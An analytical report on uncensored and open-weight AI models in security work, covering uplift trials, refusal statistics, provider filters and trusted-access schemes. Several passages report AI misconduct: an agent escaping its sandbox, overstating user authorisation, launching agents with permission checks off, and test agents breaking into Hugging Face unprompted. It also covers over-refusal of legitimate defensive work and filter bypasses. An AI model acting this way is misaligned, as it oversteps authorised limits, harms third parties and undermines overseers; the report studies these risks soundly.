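A trial on hacking shows that a negative result may mean little a few months later. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was run at the research institute RAND for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks, half of them with AI. Most differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically skilled participants.

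RAND then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck. The agent ran on commercial models that were publicly available in April 2026.

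Much of the change came from the agent acting by itself, whereas people in the first trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it. The targets were undefended practice systems, so the agent would probably do worse against a company whose staff were watching for intruders. The tests also didn't measure how much AI might help those staff. Even so, a conclusion from the first trial that AI barely helps novice hackers would have been wrong within months.

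As far as these studies show, nothing comparable has happened in laboratory biology, because a software agent can't handle cells and test tubes. The biology results may therefore stay valid for longer, although all the models Hong and colleagues used are now more than a year old.

### The part that refusals play

These trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they measure what AI adds. To measure what missing refusals add, researchers would need to give one group an ordinary chatbot and another the same model without refusals. None of the trials did this, but some of their results are relevant.

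The participants in the computer-based biology trial used commercial models with safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards. So the gain from 5% to 17% didn't depend on removing refusals. An uncensored model would have helped only where the commercial models refused. But the questions came from scientific tests, and a model might refuse more often if someone were openly planning an attack.

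Refusals were more of an obstacle in the RAND trial. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made participants less efficient. An uncensored model of equal ability would not have refused them, so the trial may understate how much such a model could help a novice.

Amazon's trial comes closest to a direct test. After finding that its model improved radiological plans, the company trained the model on examples of that kind of misuse and updated its content moderation system. When it repeated the test, the improvement no longer reached the threshold. Safeguards can apparently measurably reduce the help a model gives. However, the paper doesn't separate the effects of the training and the moderation, and only the training would carry over if someone released the model's weights.

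### What people could use instead

People who think the marginal risk is small often compare AI models with search engines. A developer of software that removes refusals told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, similar to a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. The comparison works well for a single fact already on a public website, but less well for a long problem, because a search engine can't look at a user's failed attempt and suggest what to change.

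The trials partly support both sides. Novices with AI answered far more biology questions correctly than novices with a search engine, which suggests the two aren't equivalent. But in the laboratory, step-by-step help from AI got people further through the tasks without increasing the number who finished. For now, AI seems to be roughly as helpful as a search engine for making a virus, but far more helpful for breaking into a poorly protected computer.

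To judge how much harm an uncensored model adds, it is often better to compare it with a mainstream chatbot than with a search engine, because people can trick mainstream chatbots into answering. The computer-based biology trial suggests that many people hardly need to trick them. If an ordinary chatbot will answer after a little rewording, removing its refusals saves the user only a few minutes.

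The main reply to this is that the chatbot's provider may be monitoring its use. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Some scientists do such research to prepare for outbreaks, so blocking the request may not have prevented an attack. But no provider would have seen the same request if it had been made to a model running on a home computer.

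Monitoring also makes repeated attempts riskier. When a provider closes an account, it interrupts what may be weeks of work, and its records might help the police. Someone with an uncensored model can fail repeatedly without anybody knowing. But a banned user can open another account or switch to an open-weight model, so a ban doesn't always prevent the harm. Anthropic's report can't show how many blocked users gave up.

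The cost of running a model also affects the risk. The Decoder, reporting on a British government analysis, describes recent open-weight models as much cheaper to run than closed ones. The largest still need expensive hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits the risk from the strongest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models and so has an interest in how their risk is judged. It also accepts that one skilled team can share an altered copy with many people who couldn't have made it.

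Cheap, private models also help defenders. A company can use one to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to anyone else. Defenders could do much of this with an ordinary open-weight model, though, so the benefit is a stronger reason to publish weights than to remove refusals.

### How far open-weight models trail

Since most uncensored models are altered open-weight models, the delay between closed and open-weight models limits what they can do at any given time.

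Researchers measure the delay by finding how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes estimates for general ability and for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an internet forum post, combines 17 tests.

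| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open-weight model, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
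| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The longer delay on private tests is a reason for caution about the shortest estimates. A model can do unusually well on public questions if its developer trained it on them, even by accident. All the estimates also leave out closed models that companies have built but not released.

Open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed models in hacking during most of 2025. The delay has since shrunk, but it may have stopped shrinking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June. That is a delay of about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

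A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, which it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, was probably the best such model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

For someone planning an attack, having the best model matters less than having one that is good enough for the job. Commercial models solved RAND's challenges in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would have reached that level between August and November. Uncensored copies would have followed soon afterwards, since removing refusals takes little work.

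AISI describes the gap as advance notice of when a capability will become available without the protections that closed developers can apply. In computer security, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, but a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users install it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A few months' notice is probably less useful in biology, where defences such as checks on DNA orders can take years to set up.

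People who run models at home have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from up to a year earlier. By that measure, a home user in December 2026 could have an uncensored model about as capable as the best closed models of late 2025.

The delay also affects which model is more useful to an attacker. A skilled attacker can try to trick the strongest closed model or use an uncensored one that is several months older. As long as the closed model is much better and easy to trick, the uncensored model adds little harm. It adds more if open-weight models catch up or if companies get better at protecting their closed models. Anthropic, for example, has strengthened its restrictions on biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Such improvements make closed models safer, but they also give a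 determined attacker more to gain from an uncensored one.

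## Security research: what refusals cost and what removing them gains

Stronger restrictions on closed models also affect security professionals, because much of their work looks like an attack. An analyst who finds malware on a company's server has to work out how it survives a restart, a problem its creator also had to solve. Businesses hire penetration testers to break into their systems the way a criminal would. Even a programmer fixing a flaw may need an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to check that the fix works.

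*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that the same tools can help both defenders and attackers. A defender has the permission of the computer's owner, but the wording of a request doesn't show whether the user has it. Asking the user doesn't help much, since an attacker can lie.

Some requests do contain a clue about the user's intent. A company normally has the source code (the text that programmers write) for its own products, while an attacker often has only the compiled program, the form in which users usually receive software. Anthropic therefore lets everyone use its newest models to search source code for flaws, but its filters block searches of compiled programs. Anthropic accepts that this will stop some harmless work. For example, a business that wants to check a supplier's software before installing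 it may have only the compiled version.

### Refusals at a student contest

The most detailed study of over-refusal in security work is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. It analysed 2,390 short exchanges between language models and students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which teams defend live computer systems against attacks by professionals.

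The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

It also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

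Campbell and colleagues treated every request as legitimate because the contest was authorised, and counted every refusal as a mistake. One of the more understandable refusals came when a student who wanted to train the team asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A model that knows nothing else about the situation has some reason to hesitate.

Wording also affected refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a term associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But only about one exchange in 20 contained such a term, so these terms can't account for most of the refusals. The team also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, a program that used the overall meaning of the text would pick out the refused one about 83%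 of the time. A program that used only the attack terms and claims of authorisation would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models apparently reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is harder for a defender to avoid than a few words.

Models refused students more often when they mentioned that they had permission, for instance by naming the contest or writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders). The refusal rate was 21.8% with such a statement and 11.6% without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims people make to jailbreak a model.

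A third possibility is that students explained themselves mainly when they were asking for something risky. To test this, the team resubmitted refused requests with the claim of permission removed, and the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself caused some of the refusals. However, models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the refused requests might have been accepted on a second try without any rewriting.

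The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both an attack term and a claim of permission. The other percentages in the paper imply that there were only about ten such requests, too few for the rate to be reliable.

All the refusal rates are probably too high. Software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware might contain either. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. If the software overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the overall rate would be between 8% and 9% instead of 12.2%. The error may be largest for malware analysis and system hardening, where good answers are most likely to mention malicious files and dangerous settings.

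It is also unclear how much the refusals hindered the students. The paper's methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but its results leave out that comparison. A person can reword a refused request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about AI agents, which they didn't test, because an agent might skip a refused step and then report that it had finished.

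### Refusals and filters in 2026

The three models in the contest date from 2024, and Anthropic's figures for its newer models are much lower. The company tests each model as a coding agent with the outside filters off. It makes 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or borderline ones, ten times each. The borderline requests include scanning a network and testing a website for weaknesses.

| Model | Legitimate and borderline requests answered | Malicious requests refused |
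|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Anthropic chose requests that its own rules permit, so working professionals probably meet more refusals than this. Even so, these models' trained refusals seem to be a small obstacle to ordinary security work. There is still a trade-off, as Opus 5 answered the most legitimate requests but also refused the fewest malicious ones. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but refused more legitimate ones too.

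Most complaints in 2026 have been about the filters outside the model. They began when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how two well-known researchers reacted. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even indirectly related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche found that asking for secure code was enough to set off the filter, and suspected it was reacting to keywords.

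When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, so users get a worse answer more often than no answer. According to longform.social, this happened to Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, during routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's estimate that the older model steps in during fewer than 5% of sessions. That is compatible with the complaints, because if 3% of sessions involved security work and the filter interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%. The rate can be higher on tests with more specialist questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

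Anthropic blocked some of this harmless work on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters sometimes miss harmful requests, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also more legitimate work, and Fable 5 had the widest margin of any Claude model so far.

The filters soon became stricter. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed them and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because it couldn't check their nationality. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders called on the government to reverse the decision, arguing that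 it disarmed defenders.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

The new filter may have added little safety in return. Anthropic examined Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including an open-weight one, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in playing down an embarrassing report. But if its tests are right, legitimate users lost some help to a filter that blocked something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

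Anthropic has since relaxed some of the restrictions. In July it began letting users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, and in September it extended this to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* predicts about 60% fewer interruptions per session for users of its coding tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the change as a response to a major criticism from developers.

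The 60% is an average over all users of the coding tool. A penetration tester may not have noticed any difference, because requests for penetration testing, exploits and searches of compiled programs still go to an older model. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the filters intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.8.

techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for trusted access, but objected to waiting days and handing over an identity document with no guarantee of approval. techtipsy argues that criminals just use models without safeguards.

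Some companies now sell such models to professionals. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a US start-up that removed the refusals from an open-weight model and advertises it for the security work that other models refuse. Wright calls this response to over-refusal reckless. The start-up claims that the model reasons and codes as well as before. Even if that is true, the model is better than the original at security work only on the tasks that the original refused.

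### What removing refusals gains

Isaac and Gervais (2026), of University College London, measured how much those tasks are worth in *Ablating Safety*. They altered three models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family in several ways and gave each version the same 60 requests. Thirty were authorised security tasks, such as classifying reports of software flaws, explaining which part of an update fixes a security problem, and repairing vulnerable code. Twenty were ordinary tasks, and ten were harmful requests unrelated to the authorised work.

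They used five main measures:

- refusal, the share of security tasks that the model declines
- attempts, the share that it makes a real effort to complete
- task success, a score from 0 to 1 on the security tasks
- general ability, a score from 0 to 1 on the ordinary tasks
- spillover, the share of the harmful requests that the model answers with something resembling instructions

Isaac and Gervais recorded attempts and success separately because a model can stop refusing and still produce nonsense. The table gives the averages for the three models on the other four measures.

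| Version | Refusal | Task success | General ability | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 17% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Told that the work is authorised | 11% | 0.47 | 0.75 | 7% |
| Altered at random, for comparison | 11% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal signal deleted | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| Refusal signal deleted, broader version | 9% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Trained on ordinary tasks only | 14% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 30% |
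| Trained on authorised security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Trained not to refuse, plus ordinary tasks | 0% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 27% |

Deleting the refusal signal, a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, raised task success only from 0.46 to 0.50. A random alteration did almost as well and reduced refusals by the same amount. But the deletion raised spillover from 10% to 47%, so its main effect was on requests unrelated to the work.

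Training on authorised security tasks raised task success from 0.46 to 0.87, while spillover rose only to 13%. Most of that gain must have come from doing the tasks better rather than from refusing fewer of them. The unaltered models refused 17% of the tasks. If a refused task scores zero, they averaged about 0.55 on the rest (0.46 divided by 0.83), so answering every task equally well would have raised their overall score only to about 0.55.

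These results come from only 30 answers, with ten harmful requests put to each of three models, so the difference between 10% and 13% spillover is a single answer. The increase to 47% is 11 answers, and it is more convincing because it recurred when Isaac and Gervais repeated the test three times on one of the models, with some randomness in its answers. In those repeats, spillover was 53% after the simple deletion but 3% after the broader one, so removing refusals doesn't inevitably cause a large increase in spillover.

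The small changes in task success are less reliable. In a pilot with 26 of the requests, deleting the refusal signal lowered the scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12, but in the full test it raised the scores of the two larger ones. A difference of 0.04 on 30 tasks could easily be chance.

The score of 0.87 also calls for some caution. Fixed rules marked most of the answers, and the researchers generated the training examples themselves, so the models may have learned partly what a good answer looks like. When the team ran the repaired code for four of the repair tasks, the unaltered version passed one test and the version trained on security tasks passed two.

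No model in the study had more than three billion parameters. Larger models contain more knowledge, so their refusals may withhold more useful help. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly found that larger models generally had a larger safety gap. The study also left out writing exploits, making malware and attacking live systems, tasks where refusals probably interfere most and removing them might help more. In Halloran's tests, the less damaging of the two methods raised every model's score for help with cyberattacks. Isaac and Gervais therefore give good reason to doubt that removing refusals helps much with routine defence, but little evidence about its value to a penetration tester.

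### Skill matters more than willingness

Removing a weak model's refusals would not make it good at security work, because models that all attempt the same task can differ enormously in how well they do it. Anthropic gave several models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5 succeeded in 131, though it made substantial progress in 87% of its attempts, so it was clearly attempting the task rather than refusing.

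Skill can also come from the software around a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) describes how a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to match the few security results from Anthropic that outsiders could verify. The company improved the harness, the software that gives a model tools and decides how to use them. The model still has to answer requests rather than refuse them, but that alone isn't enough.

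For many security teams, a model trained on their own kind of work may therefore be a better choice than an uncensored one. In the London study, the models trained on security tasks answered all of them, did them better and still refused most unrelated harmful requests. If someone stole such a model, it would be less useful for other kinds of harm.

Training doesn't guarantee this, though. Training on harmless, ordinary tasks raised spillover to 30%, in line with earlier findings that harmless retraining can weaken refusals. The largest of the three models answered none of the harmful requests after any kind of training, but the smaller ones sometimes became less safe. A team that trains a specialist model needs to test the model's refusals on requests outside its specialty before relying on them.

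Low spillover also doesn't rule out misuse of the specialism itself. A model trained to break into company networks is dangerous if misused, even if it refuses every question about explosives, whereas one trained to repair code is fairly harmless. Anthropic and other providers can offer vetted users models with fewer restrictions without handing over the weights.

An uncensored model needs no new training data, which helps researchers working alone, who may not have the time or examples to train a specialist model. It may also cope better than a specialist with work that changes from week to week, such as analysing unfamiliar malware.

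### What an experienced operator adds

People who want to limit uncensored models to experienced operators assume that experience makes their use safer. Experience could help most obviously by letting operators catch errors. In the London study, half of the repairs the team ran still failed after the model was trained. An experienced programmer would test a repair before using it, while a beginner might trust one that looked right.

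Other evidence supports this. In the records that Cisco Talos studied, skilled attackers got far more out of AI than beginners did. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial may not have known enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

The RAND trial seems to be weak evidence against this. AI helped novices more than skilled participants with the easiest attack, but skilled people have less to gain on an easy task. RAND's later test is stronger evidence, because an agent completed every practice attack with very little human help. As agents improve, an operator may need less expertise to get a result, but would still need enough to judge whether the result is right and the method is acceptable.

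Experience should also help with containment. Security researchers run dangerous code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop it from reaching anything else. With AI agents, the model itself may need containing. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

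In the company's own use of the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue its own goal. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but a team that generated 100,000 outputs could see up to ten.

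These incidents involved a model that still had its trained refusals, and specialists were watching it. The sandbox incident shows that even professional testing doesn't guarantee containment. Someone running an uncensored agent at home may have neither a sound sandbox nor any monitoring. An experienced operator would at least know to keep the agent away from real passwords and to record what it does.

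The operator also has to keep the work within its authorised scope, because the operator knows what the client has agreed to. A penetration tester and the client agree which systems are open to attack, and an agent that moves from the client's network to a supplier's could commit a crime on the tester's behalf. Refusals are a poor substitute for this agreement because the model can't check it. In the student contest, claims of permission were associated with more refusals. Anthropic now reports the opposite fault in Mythos 5.1, which accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

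Security work also exposes models to hostile text. Attackers can hide instructions in a file or web page, hoping an AI agent will follow them. An agent without refusals might be more likely to carry out harmful instructions like these, which gives an experienced operator another reason to limit what the agent can access. The London study didn't test this.

No trial seems to have compared the errors and accidents of experienced and inexperienced people using the same uncensored model for security work. The case that experience reduces accidents rests on indirect findings like these and on ordinary professional practice. It doesn't extend to deliberate harm, because a skilled person who wants to do harm can also check the model's output, contain its code and choose targets carefully, and will probably do more damage than a beginner.

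## What makes a setting controlled

A controlled setting needs safeguards that work even when the operator is dishonest or careless, because experience does little to stop someone who means harm. In security research, the usual safeguards are identity checks, proof that the user is authorized to test a given system, an isolated network, logs that somebody reviews, limits on what the model may attack, and the power to withdraw access. A provider that keeps its model's weights private can impose several of these on every user, but people who download a model have to apply the safeguards themselves.

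### How OpenAI's scheme grew

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that began in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's most capable model for security work. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. These safeguards could also obstruct honest work, so the company offered access for higher-risk work to people whose identity it had checked. Security teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. The rules still banned trusted users from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without authorisation.

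In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the general model it is based on. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, it could also analyse compiled programs, a task that Anthropic's filters still block for ordinary users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added tiers for people who did more to prove they were defenders. Individuals could verify themselves, and companies could apply for a whole team.

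Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were still often refusing many defenders' requests in August, when OpenAI reorganised its Daybreak scheme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without their usual filters, for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red offers specialist models for work that looks more like an attack. One of these is GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

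The company measured the difference by asking its models to do advanced work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because Sol's trained refusals stopped nearly everything. One request was for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's cookies, small files that can keep a user logged in to websites. A penetration tester might use such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it to steal that data. Of the four set-ups in the table, only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered this request.

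OpenAI wrote this test, and a completed request isn't necessarily a correct answer. On other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but worse at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the weaker results to the model's shorter reports. A team that mostly reviews code may therefore lose little by staying on Blue, where OpenAI advises most defenders to start.

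GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical, the top category on its own scale for hacking ability. The company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, has the same rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

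Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, indicates what a malicious user would gain. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The exploits could give an ordinary user of a machine full control over it.

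Astra also has much of that skill. The security lab Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. So the restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber mostly control who gets a model that will use the skill, and to a lesser extent who gets the skill itself.

### Anthropic's and Google's versions

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 resembles Daybreak Blue more than Daybreak Red, because it relaxes outside filters but keeps its trained refusals. Shao similarly describes the company's Glasswing programme as giving vetted users access to abilities that the public models might block. In October Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers of access. Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

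Relaxing filters has practical advantages over training a model to refuse less. A provider can switch a filter back on for one suspicious user within minutes. Someone who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights would have a model that already answers nearly all of OpenAI's advanced requests. A thief with Mythos 5.1's weights would still have to remove its refusals, although studies of open-weight models suggest that this would take little work. But relaxing filters helps only with requests the model itself will answer, and there can be very few of those, as Sol's 2.0% shows.

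In April AlternativeTo contrasted Anthropic, which had offered its first Mythos model to a small group of major companies, with OpenAI, which presented its scheme as open to any verified defender. The contrast has since weakened. CyberMaterial, a newsletter, reported in June that only about 30 partners could use OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber also went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, though OpenAI said all Red customers would get it over the following weeks.

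### Checking who the user is

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who want trusted access must pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. These checks deter people who would only dare to act anonymously, make it harder for banned users to return, and give the police a name if something goes wrong. But an identity document doesn't show what its holder intends, and criminals can buy or forge one.

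Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones.

| | Genuine | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 9,405 | 5 | 9,410 |
| Rejected | 495 | 95 | 590 |

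The check keeps out 95 malicious users and lets in five, about one in every 1,900 people admitted. It also rejects 495 genuine users, who make up 84% of everyone it rejects. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is a criminal, and a provider that reported rejected applicants to the police would mostly be reporting innocent people.

A stricter check might stop 99% of malicious applicants and reject 15% of genuine ones. Only one malicious user would get in, but the check would shut out 1,485 genuine users. For each of the four additional attackers it kept out, about 250 more genuine users would lose access. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model can do. Four more criminals might do little damage with a model that helps them read malware reports, but they could do a great deal with one that can break into well-protected systems.

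An appeal could give access to many of the genuine applicants the original check rejected. If a more careful review accepted 80% of the 495 genuine applicants and 5% of the 95 malicious ones, only 99 genuine applicants would remain without access, but the number of malicious users with access would double to about ten.

The example assumes that everyone applies once. A criminal who could apply ten times under different names, with a 5% chance each time, would have about a 40% chance of getting in. Requiring government ID helps mainly by making it harder to apply again under another name.

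Criminals can also skip the check by stealing the account of someone who has passed it. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the 9,405 genuine accounts, about nine more criminals would have access, more than the five who got past the check. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password useless by itself. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber from other software must also come from networks OpenAI has approved, unless a customer arranges otherwise. These measures are a good reply to the objection that accounts will be stolen, but they don't stop a dishonest employee with a key or a thief who already controls the researcher's computer.

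A company that runs a downloaded model on its own server can copy most of this, since it knows its staff and can issue them the same keys. An identity check has no purpose for someone running a model alone at home, because they would be checking themselves.

### Proving permission

A verified professional can still attack a system without permission. OpenAI's August announcement lists "legal attestations", in which users formally vouch for their work, and restrictions on approved uses. It doesn't mention checking with the owners of the systems that users test. An attestation doesn't stop users from lying, but it makes honest users think about what the client has agreed to and makes dishonest ones easier to sue or prosecute.

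A provider could also confirm a penetration tester's contract with the client, though this would be slow and some clients would object to sharing the contract. For a website, it could ask the owner to put a code on the site to show that they control it, as some online services already do.

Neither method works for much of the most valuable research. Anyone may study a copy of Firefox or Linux on their own computer, so a researcher needs no one's permission. An attacker can study the same copy, and the provider can't know in advance whether a user who finds a flaw will exploit it or report it so that the developers can fix it.

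A contract binds the tester whatever software the tester uses, so it works equally well with a downloaded model. A client can insist on seeing the tester's procedures before signing. But a downloaded model has no outside party that can refuse to run it until the tester produces the contract.

### Isolating the test network

A sandbox limits the damage when a model does something nobody intended. OpenAI advises its Daybreak customers to run security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. OpenAI doesn't require this for access, so its vetting doesn't guarantee that a customer's setting is safe.

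OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 show how isolation can fail. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other people, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been running them on an internal test with reduced refusals for hacking. The agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of their assigned task, though nobody had told them to attack it.

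Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a later technical report in which OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

This was a controlled setting by most standards, with expert staff, a test environment and no outside users. The incident is strong evidence that lowering refusals can be dangerous even when everyone involved has good intentions, but weaker evidence that the lowered refusals caused the break-in. Models mainly refuse things that users ask for, and these agents chose the attack themselves, so they might have done the same with their refusals intact. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the test with the ordinary version in a safer environment. The company says it has since introduced stricter isolation for Astra and similar models.

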